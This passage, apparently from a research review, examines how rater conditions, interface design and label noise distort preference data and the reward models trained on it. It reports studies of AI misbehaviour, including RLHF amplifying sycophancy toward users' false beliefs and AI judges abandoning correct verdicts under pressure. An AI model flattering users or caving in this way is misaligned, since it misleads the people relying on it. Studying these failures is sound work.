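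Rubrics move the interpretation to an earlier stage, where a person can inspect it. Experts only have to write the criteria once, and a model can then apply them to any number of responses. But writing them is slow. Scale AI's ResearchRubrics, a 2025 test of research reports, took more than 2,800 hours of human work for about 2,500 criteria, or over an hour each.

People find it hard to list everything that matters before they see what can go wrong. In 2024, Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine practitioners evaluate language-model outputs and found that people needed criteria to grade the outputs but also discovered their criteria by grading, which the researchers called criteria drift. For example, a physician might not think to write "doesn't repeat the word 'journey'" until a chatbot has repeated it.

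Rubrics can also give too much weight to qualities that break down easily into checkable items. Suppose a physician values candour and warmth equally. For candour, they write three criteria worth 4 points each: the survival rate, the chance that the cancer returns and the side effects of treatment. For warmth, they can think of only one, "acknowledges the patient's fear", and give it 5 points. An answer that meets only the candour criteria scores 12 out of 17, while one that meets only the warmth criterion scores 5. Decision analysts call this splitting bias. The physician could correct it by giving the warmth criterion more points, but only if they noticed that candour had received 12 in total.

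Working through a long list may also blur differences between responses. In Wilson and Schooler's second study, 243 students chose university courses, and some of them evaluated every course on every attribute. Their choices matched expert opinion less well than the control group's did, and the exercise made the courses seem more alike. The problem may be smaller for rubrics, because a rubric adds up the points for the rater, while these students had to reach an overall verdict themselves.

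### What raters leave unsaid

Raters can easily name and point to length, layout, factual errors and missing steps. Tact, humour, originality and rhythm are harder, partly because they belong to the whole response rather than to one passage. Restraint is even harder, because a rater may be grateful that an answer about drinking doesn't lecture them but have no sentence to highlight.

Some moral judgements have the same problem. Psychologists call it "moral dumbfounding" when people are sure something is wrong but can't give a convincing reason. A rater might find a joke degrading, fail to explain why, and complain that it is off-topic instead.

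Training on critiques alone would therefore tend to undervalue these qualities. Suppose accuracy and tact each influence 100 judgements, but raters mention accuracy 90 times and tact only 30 times. A model that learns priorities from the comments would treat accuracy as three times as important. Nobody seems to have measured the real rates for chatbot responses. A click could still reflect the influence of tact, as long as the rater chose before looking for something to write.

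## How do text length, medium, order and fatigue change the answers?

In every feedback format, raters start by reading the responses, or sometimes listening to them. How well they do so depends on how long the responses are, which one comes first, what else the form asks and how many responses they have already judged. These conditions can affect a click, a score or a critique.

### Long responses and skimming

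A typical adult reads about 240 words a minute, so the thousand or so words in a HelpSteer3-Preference comparison take about four minutes to read properly. But a rater can see at a glance which response is longer or has more headings. Longer responses take more work to fact-check but no more work to compare at a glance, so raters are more tempted to judge them by length and formatting.

Timings suggest that some raters skim. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven raters compared 60 pairs of 450-word stories and scored them on six qualities. The median time was 5.2 minutes per pair, but the fastest rater's median was 1.8 minutes. To read both stories in full in that time, the rater would have had to read 500 words a minute and spend no time scoring. The researchers kept this rater's answers, partly because the rater reads professionally and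 worked at a steady pace.

For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 lawyers to judge legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three levels of quality. In each comparison task, the lawyers compared three documents in every possible pairing, taking a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison. The reported differences in length imply that the three documents totaled roughly 4,000 words. Three comparisons took about six minutes, enough time to read about a third of those words at a normal pace.

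### Do raters prefer longer responses?

In the lawyers' comparisons, the better document was also the longer one 99.3% of the time, so their choices could have reflected a preference for either quality or length. To separate the two, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. They kept the "excellent" document in each pair and regenerated the weaker one so that it was longer by about as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers then chose the excellent document 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%.

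Suppose quality adds Q percentage points to the excellent document's share, and being longer adds L:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 points for length and 7.0 for quality, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from about 44% to 94%. The lawyers may have had good reason to favor the longer version, since it may have covered more points. But in the original comparisons, they chose the better document about as often when the lengths differed by less than 337 words (64.0%) as when they differed by more than 961 (65.7%). They may have responded more to which document was longer than to how much it added.

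Length could also account for much of the apparent benefit of comparing documents instead of scoring them with a rubric. Originally, comparisons favoured the better document 66.9% of the time and rubric scores only 54.2%. By the equations above, the figure for comparisons would be 57.0% if neither document had a length advantage. However, that estimate covers only some of the pairs, and length may have helped the rubric scores too.

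*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found no general preference for padded or stylised text. The study used GPT-4o to rewrite responses to emphasise one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three raters judged each of 100 pairs. The correlation between having more of a feature and winning was slightly negative, averaging −0.12 across the five features. However, most of these raters worked in unusually good conditions. For every feature except vagueness, they judged at most three pairs per study and had to justify each choice in detail. The added length was also mostly padding, whereas the lawyers' longer documents may have contained extra analysis.

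Ordinary preference data tends to show a small effect of length. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones. In *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, raters tended to favour the longer response when the difference was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several datasets in which raters chose the longer response more often, and research suggesting that training greatly amplifies a slight skew. These correlations could reflect either a bias or a sensible preference for complete answers. The evidence suggests that raters don't always favour longer responses, but are more likely to when the extra words could plausibly add substance and checking would take time.

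### Confident errors

Besides its length, the six-paragraph sunset explanation has the advantage of stating its mistake as plain fact. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether this kind of confidence hides errors. They gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of raters marked errors, another scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third scored how assertive the responses were. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

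Raters missed more factual errors than Hosking and colleagues did, especially in assertive responses. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. Assertiveness correlated with overall quality scores at 0.68, but this doesn't prove that confidence raised the scores, since good responses may sound more confident. The error counts are better evidence, though the researchers acknowledge that their own checks weren't strictly unbiased.

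Asking about accuracy separately doesn't fully solve the problem. To check whether raters were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues included responses that a model had written for a different prompt. Raters correctly called these responses irrelevant. They also marked them as less factual, even though the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. This looks like the halo effect that Nisbett and Wilson found with the cold teacher.

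### The same words, read or heard

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, compared ratings of the same responses in text and audio. They took 100 conversations from PRISM, each with two possible responses, and made audio versions with a synthetic voice. The analysis covered 94 raters, who each either read or heard the responses to 20 prompts. For each prompt, raters scored both responses on a slider with hidden numbers, then chose a winner or called a tie. Each response received about nine ratings in each medium.

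| | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one person's rating | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Rating increase for a one-standard-deviation increase in length | 4.9 points | 3.5 points |
| Average gap between scores when people chose a winner | 41.7 points | 27.9 points |
| Average time per pair | 79 s | 136 s |

The differences in reliability could easily be due to chance. In both media, one person's score is a poor predictor of other people's scores, and it took three or four raters to reach moderate reliability.

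Broukhim and colleagues checked whether readers and listeners gave the higher average score to the same response on each prompt. They did on 53 of the 100 prompts, about what chance would produce. Some of the mismatch is probably noise. Readers and listeners agreed more often when both had a clear favourite, and the study had no second group of readers, so it can't show how often two groups of readers would agree. But noise is unlikely to explain all of the mismatch. A statistical model fitted the data significantly better when the effect of the medium on preferences could vary by prompt. The higher-scoring response also differed between text and audio on 68% of prompts that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of self-contained ones.

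One reason may be that readers assessed the content, while listeners imagined someone talking to them. In their written justifications, listeners more often used words such as "user" and "help", while readers more often mentioned "detail".

The smaller effect of length in audio is plausible, because a listener can't skim or see how long a response is. But the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.045), and in a follow-up with other voices on 30 of the prompts, the effect was not smaller for every voice. The length effect was 5.3 points for text and ranged from 1.8 to 6.7 for the four voices. It was strongest for the fastest voice and weaker for the two slowest than for the original. Listeners may resent a long answer more when it is read slowly, though four voices are too few to be sure.

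### What comes first

Broukhim and colleagues showed or played the two responses one after the other. People scored the second about 2.6 points higher on a 100-point scale, with no significant difference between text and audio. That gap is small, but it could decide a close comparison. If a developer always put the new model's response second, that model would seem better than it was. Randomising the order prevents this but makes raters disagree more, since half of them see each response second. The Cheems raters showed no significant preference for either position, so the effect may depend on how the interface presents the responses.

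The order of questions can matter too. In a 2022 experiment by Jacob Beck and colleagues, raters decided whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. They marked 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second. One explanation is that raters who object to a tweet use the first label they are offered. Once they have called it offensive, they may feel less need to call it hateful.

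*Annotation Sensitivity* (Kern, Eckman and colleagues, 2023) reports Beck's figures and follows up with a five-design experiment using 917 raters and 3,000 tweets. Eckman and colleagues also describe this experiment in their course.

| Design | Offensive | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Each tweet: hate speech, then offensive | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Each tweet: offensive, then hate speech | 58.5% | 28.2% |
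| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Switching the order of the two questions for each tweet changed the hate-speech rate by only 1.4 points, much less than in Beck's experiment. Putting both questions on one screen, which saves clicks, produced the lowest rates for both labels. When raters went through all their tweets twice, once for each label, they applied the second label less often. Kern and colleagues suggest that the raters were tired by the second round. The raters may also have read less carefully because they had already seen the tweets.

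Preference forms also often ask several questions. A rater who has just scored correctness, as in HelpSteer2-Preference, might give it more weight when choosing the better response. The hate-speech results make this effect plausible but can't show its size.

Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023), in *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, tried to improve the interface used by six trained raters at Google, who had spent at least six months picking the best of five summaries. The new interface let raters highlight a word everywhere it appeared in the article and summaries, but their average agreement (kappa) fell from 0.59 to 0.46. Highlighting may not have caused the drop, because the new interface also asked raters to rank as many of the best summaries as they liked, and they were new to it. Agreement rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items.

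### Fatigue and practice

Raters who speed up, as tired raters presumably do, don't always give worse answers. In a study by Broukhim and colleagues, the trend implies that people spent about 40% less time on the last of 20 text items than on the first, yet their scores didn't drift up or down. This counts against assuming that faster answers mean less effort, since people may just have learned the task.

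Stable scores aren't necessarily accurate, however, since a bored rater could give every response a 70. Something similar seems to have happened in a follow-up where 22 people heard the earlier conversation read aloud in one voice, as the faster half barely distinguished between responses. Broukhim and colleagues can't tell whether the set-up bored these raters or the sample was unlucky. They conclude that sessions of up to an hour are viable, but their text sessions averaged only 27 minutes.

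*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear decline in agreement over longer periods. Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over seven batches, their agreement fell from 0.92 to 0.60, and two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Speed again explained little of the decline, since agreement held steady between the first and second batches, when the students sped up most. It fell most sharply after their pace had levelled off.

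Fatigue is one possible cause of the decline in agreement, but the students may also have worked together less as exams approached. Agreement was 0.98 on the 901 tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of one another, based on the timestamps, and 0.65 on those labelled more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues say that the students worked independently and couldn't see one another's labels, but such close timing and near-perfect agreement would also occur if they had sometimes sat together and talked. In that case, the early agreement was inflated, and part of the apparent decline came from working apart.

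Few studies have directly measured fatigue by format. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour for two-way choices and 0.06 for five-point ratings, but it had only five raters per format, so the difference means little. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) models tired raters using assumed values because it found no published ones for how fatigue affects particular tasks.

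### Stress, pay and working conditions

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that a rater's emotional state could affect the reward model. They suggest that people under sustained strain may come to prefer responses that offer immediate, unconditional emotional validation. If many raters work under the same strain, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

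Suppose raters make 20% of their judgements under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating response. The overall share choosing that response rises by 0.2 × 15, or 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53% increases the Bradley–Terry score gap from 0 to 0.12. Hiring more raters under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift. It would also add limited precision, because people who share conditions give correlated answers. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters give about as much precision as 48 independent ones.

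The arithmetic is sound, but all these inputs are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have collected no data from raters, and most of the public evidence of strain they cite comes from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. Their planned pilot would measure the emotional style of an open model's responses at three stages of training. It could show whether their measures work, but not whether stressed raters caused the style. To test for that causal link, they suggest comparing people's ratings under neutral and stressful conditions, in a study that would need ethical review.

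Pay also gives raters a reason to change how they work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models raters who decide how carefully to work based on how the developer designs the system. Most of Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters earned $1 per submission, or about $15 an hour. Working twice as fast would have doubled their hourly rate, but they had little to gain because of the three-item limit. Someone judging hundreds of responses at a fixed price has a much stronger reason to skim.

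Gooding and colleagues paid their raters by the day to remove that incentive, but they suspect that people may still praise a tool to protect their jobs. All six raters said the highlighting tool was useful, although one never used it. Raters who depend on a developer for work might be just as reluctant to report that the instructions are confusing or the daily target is too high.

Raters in these studies may also have had better conditions than many commercial raters. Broukhim and colleagues paid $12 an hour for a single session, and Yang and colleagues let lawyers take up to 20 minutes per judgement. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of low pay, high volumes and insecure contracts across commercial data work, but only in general terms. If those reports also hold for preference rating, commercial raters probably skim more often than raters did in these short research sessions.

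## Which distortions does a reward model average out, and which does it learn?

Misclicks and a liking for confident prose both produce wrong labels, but they affect a Bradley–Terry model very differently. A misclick is as likely to help one response as the other, whereas a liking for confident prose pushes most raters the same way.

### When labels flip at random

Suppose a share e of labels flips at random, and P is the chance that a rater really prefers A. The data record a win for A if the rater preferred A and the label survived, or if the rater preferred B and the label flipped:

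observed share for A = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = (1 − 2e)P + e

If A's true score is 2 higher than B's, P is 0.88. With e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.73, and the fitted gap is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99. This is about half the true gap, but A still scores higher than B, as it would for any e below 0.5.

| True gap | True share for A | Observed share, e = 0.2 | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 57% | 0.30 |
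| 2 | 88% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 98% | 79% | 1.32 |

Random error shrinks large gaps most. When raters pick the wrong response a fifth of the time, even a hopeless response wins that often, so the fitted gap can never exceed 1.39. This does some lasting damage because the reward model understates how much worse a dangerous answer is than a dull one. A developer who knows the error rate, e, can correct for this by subtracting e from the observed share of wins and dividing the result by 1 − 2e.

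Otherwise the cost is mostly the money spent on extra labels. On a close pair, A's lead over 50% falls to 60% of its true size, so detecting it takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a simulation in which Bradley–Terry noise changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels. The scaling trend kept the same form as without noise, though the fit was slightly looser. The researchers suspect that the noise needs more comparisons to average out.

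### When raters share a bonus

Suppose that, on careful reading, Response A of the two sunset explanations deserves to score 1 higher than Response B, so 73% of raters should choose it. But every rater also adds 1.5 to B's score because it is long and sounds confident. The observed gap is then 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and only 38% choose A.

The developer's estimate of that share has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 labels and half a point with 10,000. As labels accumulate, the estimate approaches 38%, so the extra data only makes the developer more confident in the wrong winner.

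*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that if each response carries its own fixed bonus, Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, so the fit would not reveal the problem. The learned score is quality plus bonus, and a worse response scores higher than a better one when its advantage in bonus is larger than its deficit in quality.

A reward model can learn a distortion even when raters don't influence one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that effects independent across raters cancel only if they also centre on the true preference. For example, a thousand people who never meet can all slightly overrate long responses, and averaging their ratings won't remove that bias.

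### When some differences are easier to miss

Raters may also have no bias towards any response and still produce the wrong ranking. In Xing's model, the log-odds of a choice are:

log-odds = default + attention × true difference

The default covers bonuses like those just described. Attention measures how much of the true difference the rater notices, and it can vary from pair to pair. A 50–50 split may therefore mean that two responses are equally good or that one has a serious flaw nobody spotted, but Bradley–Terry treats both cases as a tie.

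Xing gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true scores are 2, 1 and 0. Perhaps C contains an error that B openly contradicts and A avoids without mentioning, so raters notice it mainly when C appears next to B. In one version of the example, with 100 comparisons of each pair, the results are roughly as follows.

| Pair | Wins for the better response | Wins for the worse response |
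|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

The majority picks the better response in every pair. But when every pair gets the same number of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks responses by total wins, so it puts B first, with 128 wins to A's 120. More data of the same kind won't change that.

Unlike a shared bonus, uneven attention can leave a trace, because no single set of scores fits the choices perfectly. Xing looked for this trace in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public chooses between two models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds was circular, compared with the 2.5% that sampling noise alone would produce on average (p = 0.008). The excess is real but small, and Xing notes that pooling different prompts and voters could also cause it.

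### Corrupting labels on purpose

Wu, whose raters mostly failed to notice swapped choices, also measured how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu used Anthropic's public preference data, with 160,800 pairs for training and 8,552 for testing, and swapped the chosen and rejected responses in 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training pairs. Wu then trained DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (about 2 billion) as reward models on the altered data.

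The average margin between chosen and rejected responses halved at 16.3% corruption for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy on the test pairs barely changed at first.

| Labels swapped | Fall in DeBERTa's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 17.4 points, down to chance |

Random error should produce roughly this pattern, a smaller margin with nearly the same accuracy. By the formula above, flipping 25% of labels at random should halve small gaps, and a lower flip rate should halve large ones, while the order survives. A reward model should also become less confident as its data gets worse. Wu interprets the pattern as a failure of the accuracy measure, which would let a developer miss serious corruption, and that is partly fair.

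The individual test pairs give better evidence of harm. With 10% of labels corrupted, DeBERTa ranked 11% of the pairs in the opposite order from the clean model, and with 30% corrupted, it reversed 20%. Retraining on clean labels with a different random seed would presumably reverse some pairs too.

Swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping them on the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact. This is worrying because raters are least stable on close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the affected group, and a tired rater who guesses would get about half of them right, so the experiment resembles a shared bias on close pairs more than it resembles fatigue.

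Wu then tested best-of-n selection. A language model wrote 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each corrupted reward model selected the response it scored highest from samples of up to 64, and the clean reward model scored the selections. At 50% corruption, selection did no better than choosing at random. The corrupted model's own scores still rose with larger samples, because the highest of 64 scores is nearly always higher than the highest of four, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the responses were steadily improving.

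Random errors also seemed to push the models towards using length as a shortcut. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with clean labels to 0.29 at 30% corruption. Wu also reports 0.39 at 50% corruption, where the labels are pure noise, but that is a rank correlation, so it isn't comparable with the 0.16. The ordinary correlation at 50% was 0.15.

The clean model was clean only relative to Anthropic's original labels. Any preference for longer responses that the original raters shared was in the training data, the test pairs and the model that scored the picks, so none of these experiments could detect it. The original labels also contain mistakes. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% are wrong, based on 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. That estimate looks low, because if every pair had a right answer and both groups made independent mistakes equally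 often, 63% agreement would mean each group was wrong about 25% of the time.

### Five versions of a task, five models

Kern and colleagues tested an unintended distortion. They trained a separate classifier on the labels from each of their five versions of the tweet-labelling task. Each classifier started from BERT, a small language model, and learned from the same 2,250 tweets, with three labels per tweet. Kern and colleagues then compared the classifiers' predictions on other tweets. The table shows agreement between versions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

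| | Raters' majority labels | Classifiers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language: one-screen version against the other four | 0.63–0.66 | 0.68–0.75 |
| Offensive language: the other four against each other | 0.70–0.74 | 0.86–0.90 |
| Hate speech: all five against each other | 0.48–0.60 | 0.75–0.84 |

The classifiers agree with one another more than their training labels do, so training seems to have averaged out a lot of noise. But the version that put both questions on one screen differs more from the others after training than before. Its raters marked fewer tweets as offensive, and the classifier appears to have learned that lower rate as if it were a fact about the tweets.

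Some of the agreement may instead have arisen because all five classifiers started from the same language model, which may have led them to rely on the same easy cues, such as swear words. The classifiers did no better on test labels from their own version of the task than on labels from another version. Bansal and colleagues, by contrast, found that reward models tended to do better when evaluated in the feedback format they were trained on.

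### What seven datasets reward

If shared preferences survive training, it helps to know what they are. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, searched for them in seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what they might be. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each pair of responses using a few of 32 learned differences. They then used a language model to put each difference into words and a regression to estimate how much that difference changed a response's chance of winning, holding length constant. They left out questions with a correct answer, such as maths.

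| Dataset | Feature of the response | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice on mindset | +17 |
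| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit | Slang and informal language | +7 |

A simple model with about four active features per pair achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. In Community Alignment, 60% of raters' written explanations of their choices matched at least one active feature, compared with 33% for randomly chosen features.

Some preferences, especially those for direct answers and structured layouts, recur across datasets, but others conflict. Jokes help a response on Reddit and hurt it in HH-RLHF, so a developer who mixes the two datasets trains the reward model on contradictory preferences. The datasets differ in their users, prompts and responses as well as their interfaces, so these conflicts can't be attributed to format.

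These are correlations, and it often isn't clear whether a feature reflects a value, a shortcut or a coincidence. Raters probably penalised mentions of sustainability because they were digressions. Movva and colleagues found that the topic was mostly irrelevant to the prompts where it came up. Hostility to environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, since 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model could still learn to mark down sustainability where it is relevant.

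The penalty for uncertainty in HH-RLHF is similarly ambiguous. Raters may reasonably prefer an answer to a dodge, but the model may learn to avoid expressing any doubt.

Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels where voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 from 8.9%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, to 46.2%, with no detectable loss elsewhere. But the voters may have really preferred the unsafe answers, and overruling them was a policy decision rather than a correction of measurement error.

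### How training enlarges a small bias

A modest bias in a reward model can become a large one in the chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse this for answers that endorse a user's false belief. In the standard account of RLHF, training multiplies the odds of each kind of answer by an exponential factor:

new odds = old odds × exp(pressure × reward gap)

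Pressure is how hard the developer optimises. Suppose a chatbot starts out agreeing with a false belief half the time, and raters' politeness raises the reward for agreeing by 0.4, equivalent to a 60–40 preference. At a pressure of 1, the chatbot agrees 60% of the time, and at a pressure of 5, 88%. Real rewards vary within each kind of answer, and a few very high-scoring examples can matter more than the average. Increasing n in best-of-n has a similar effect, because it selects answers with higher scores, where the favoured kind is over-represented.

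Random error doesn't grow in this way. *Reward Bias Substitution* notes that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as changing the optimisation pressure. If random flips shrink all the gaps between rewards by about the same proportion, the developer can compensate by optimising harder. But when the distortion is a shared bonus, optimising harder increases its effect.

Reward models can also acquire biases that their raters don't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that raters slightly disliked padding and flattery, but that preference models diverged from them on the same kind of pairs. If longer responses in the training data also tend to be better, a model can learn to reward length itself. Retraining on pairs that isolated each feature only modestly reduced the mismatch between models and raters.

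Correcting one bias may strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports that penalising length while training a small Llama model made its answers shorter, as intended, but also more overconfident, and less accurate on open-ended questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged. The paper's survey of 30 published works on correcting such biases found that none reported enough evidence to show that the bias had been removed rather than replaced by another.

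### Giving raters different weights

A standard statistical method for handling unreliable raters is to estimate how reliable each one is and give more weight to the more reliable ones. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this for two public datasets. In one of them, MultiPref, the average reliability score was 0.646, and most raters scored between 0.5 and 0.8. The very low scores came mainly from people who had labelled too few items for their reliability to be judged.

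Estimating each rater's reliability should help with careless raters. But without known answers, a method has to infer reliability largely from agreement, so a physicist who is the only rater to catch the mistake about red light looks unreliable. A single score per rater is also too simple if reliability depends on the subject. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that raters' personal characteristics barely predicted their inconsistency, which varied with the topic.

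A developer can't always sort raters into groups with different tastes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise choices alone can't identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of at least three responses.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weight of each label instead of each rater. The method multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by a "rationality" parameter, β, which developers usually fix at 1. A language model estimates how likely the rater's choice is to reflect a cognitive bias, and the method lowers β accordingly. When two scores start out equal, a label with a β of 0.1 pushes them apart a tenth as strongly as a label with a β of 1. The estimate depends on which answer the rater chose, so a label keeps its full weight when the rater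 avoids a well-known bias.

One experiment used questions designed to trigger biases such as anchoring, and simulated raters who gave the biased answer three times out of four. Before training, the language model answered 42.4% of the test questions correctly. Training it in the usual way lowered that to 1.8%, while training it with varying β raised it to 67.6%.

The method's benefit depends heavily on how accurately the bias detector spots each bias. The improvement over ordinary training exceeded 80 points for biases it spotted with more than 85% accuracy, but was at most one point for those it spotted less than 55% of the time. The detector also needed 20 labelled examples of each bias, to correct cases where it consistently pointed the wrong way. And every question had a right answer. In effect, the method overrides people's choices when an AI model detects a mistake, which is reasonable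 for a probability puzzle. It is much less clear how it should treat a rater who prefers comfort to survival rates. Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism, but argue that they reinterpret choices only where decades of psychology have shown that people go wrong.

### Bias and value look the same in the data

All these corrections run into the same obstacle. Suppose 62% of raters choose the longer sunset explanation, B. At least three accounts fit equally well:

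- B is better by 0.5, and raters judged it accurately.
- A is better by 1, and raters gave B a bonus of 1.5 for length.
- B is better by 5, and raters noticed only a tenth of the difference.

Each account gives log-odds of 0.5 in B's favour, and so the same 62% probability of choosing B. Xing proves more generally that, for any set of true scores, some combination of attention and defaults reproduces the observed choices. So we can't tell which account is right by using a bigger reward model or collecting more choices of the same kind.

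In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had reached a similar conclusion about human behaviour in general. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because a full description of human bias is complicated. Besides knowing that people anchor on irrelevant numbers, one would need to know how strongly, for whom, and why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

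To tell raters' preferences from their mistakes, we have to assume something about people or measure something besides their choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) favours an assumption called resource rationality, that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. This would make "raters missed the error because checking was slow" more plausible than "raters like errors". That seems right to me, but it leaves open how many raters missed the error.

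Experiments can supply the missing measurement. When the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* compared the same excellent documents with longer alternatives, the change in their choices gave an estimate of how much length influenced them. Response times might also help. Xing analysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. It was almost impossible to tell from a single choice how large the difference was, but people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. But bars are far simpler than chatbot responses, and response times didn't help Kaufmann and colleagues with real preference data.

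### Do AI judges escape the problem?

Developers increasingly use language models as judges. These models don't get tired or bored, but they do respond to the format of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models, including GPT-5.4, judge the 3,000 tweets from the five-version experiment under twelve versions of the task. The versions differed in whether the model judged tweets one at a time or in batches of six, whether it answered both questions together, and whether it had to state its confidence.

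When a model repeated the same version, its labels agreed closely, with a median kappa of 0.91. Between different versions, the median fell to 0.76. The share of tweets marked as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%, depending on the model and version.

| Spread of results across versions (standard deviation) | Human raters | AI judges |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
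| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Asking both questions together lowered the share of tweets that people marked as offensive by about 6 points but raised the share that the models marked by about 3 points. The comparison is rough because the people and the models were given different sets of versions. Still, a developer can't assume that a format tested on people will work the same way on an AI judge.

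When a thousand people label a dataset, some of their quirks cancel out, but when one model labels all of it, the same quirk can affect every label. Running the model again will mostly reproduce that quirk, so high agreement between repeated runs may be misleading.

AI judges also reach different verdicts when they score responses than when they compare them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs both ways. In 3,662 of them, GPT-5 gave both responses the same score out of 100, although a reference standard favoured one. When it compared those pairs directly, it picked a winner 97.9% of the time, and its accuracy was 78.5%. It could evidently tell many of the responses apart even though it had given them the same round number.

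*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the opposite danger with two small, older OpenAI models. The average scores they gave two sets of responses differed by less than 0.4 points out of 10, yet in comparisons they kept picking winners, and often picked a different one when asked again. Comparisons can reveal a real difference that scores hide or produce a false one between equally good responses, and the developer needs an outside standard to tell which has happened.

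Wu tested whether fifteen AI judges would stand by their choices. After each judge had picked a response and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had picked the other one. Nine judges accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. Some judges seem to have relied on rereading their own explanations to catch the error. When DeepSeek-R1's first answer contained only its choice, its acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Open pressure was far more effective than a false report. When told that the other response was much better and that they should reconsider, the judges typically gave way about 91% of the time. A pipeline that asks for one verdict with no follow-up wouldn't trigger either failure, but one in which judges debate or review each other's verdicts might.

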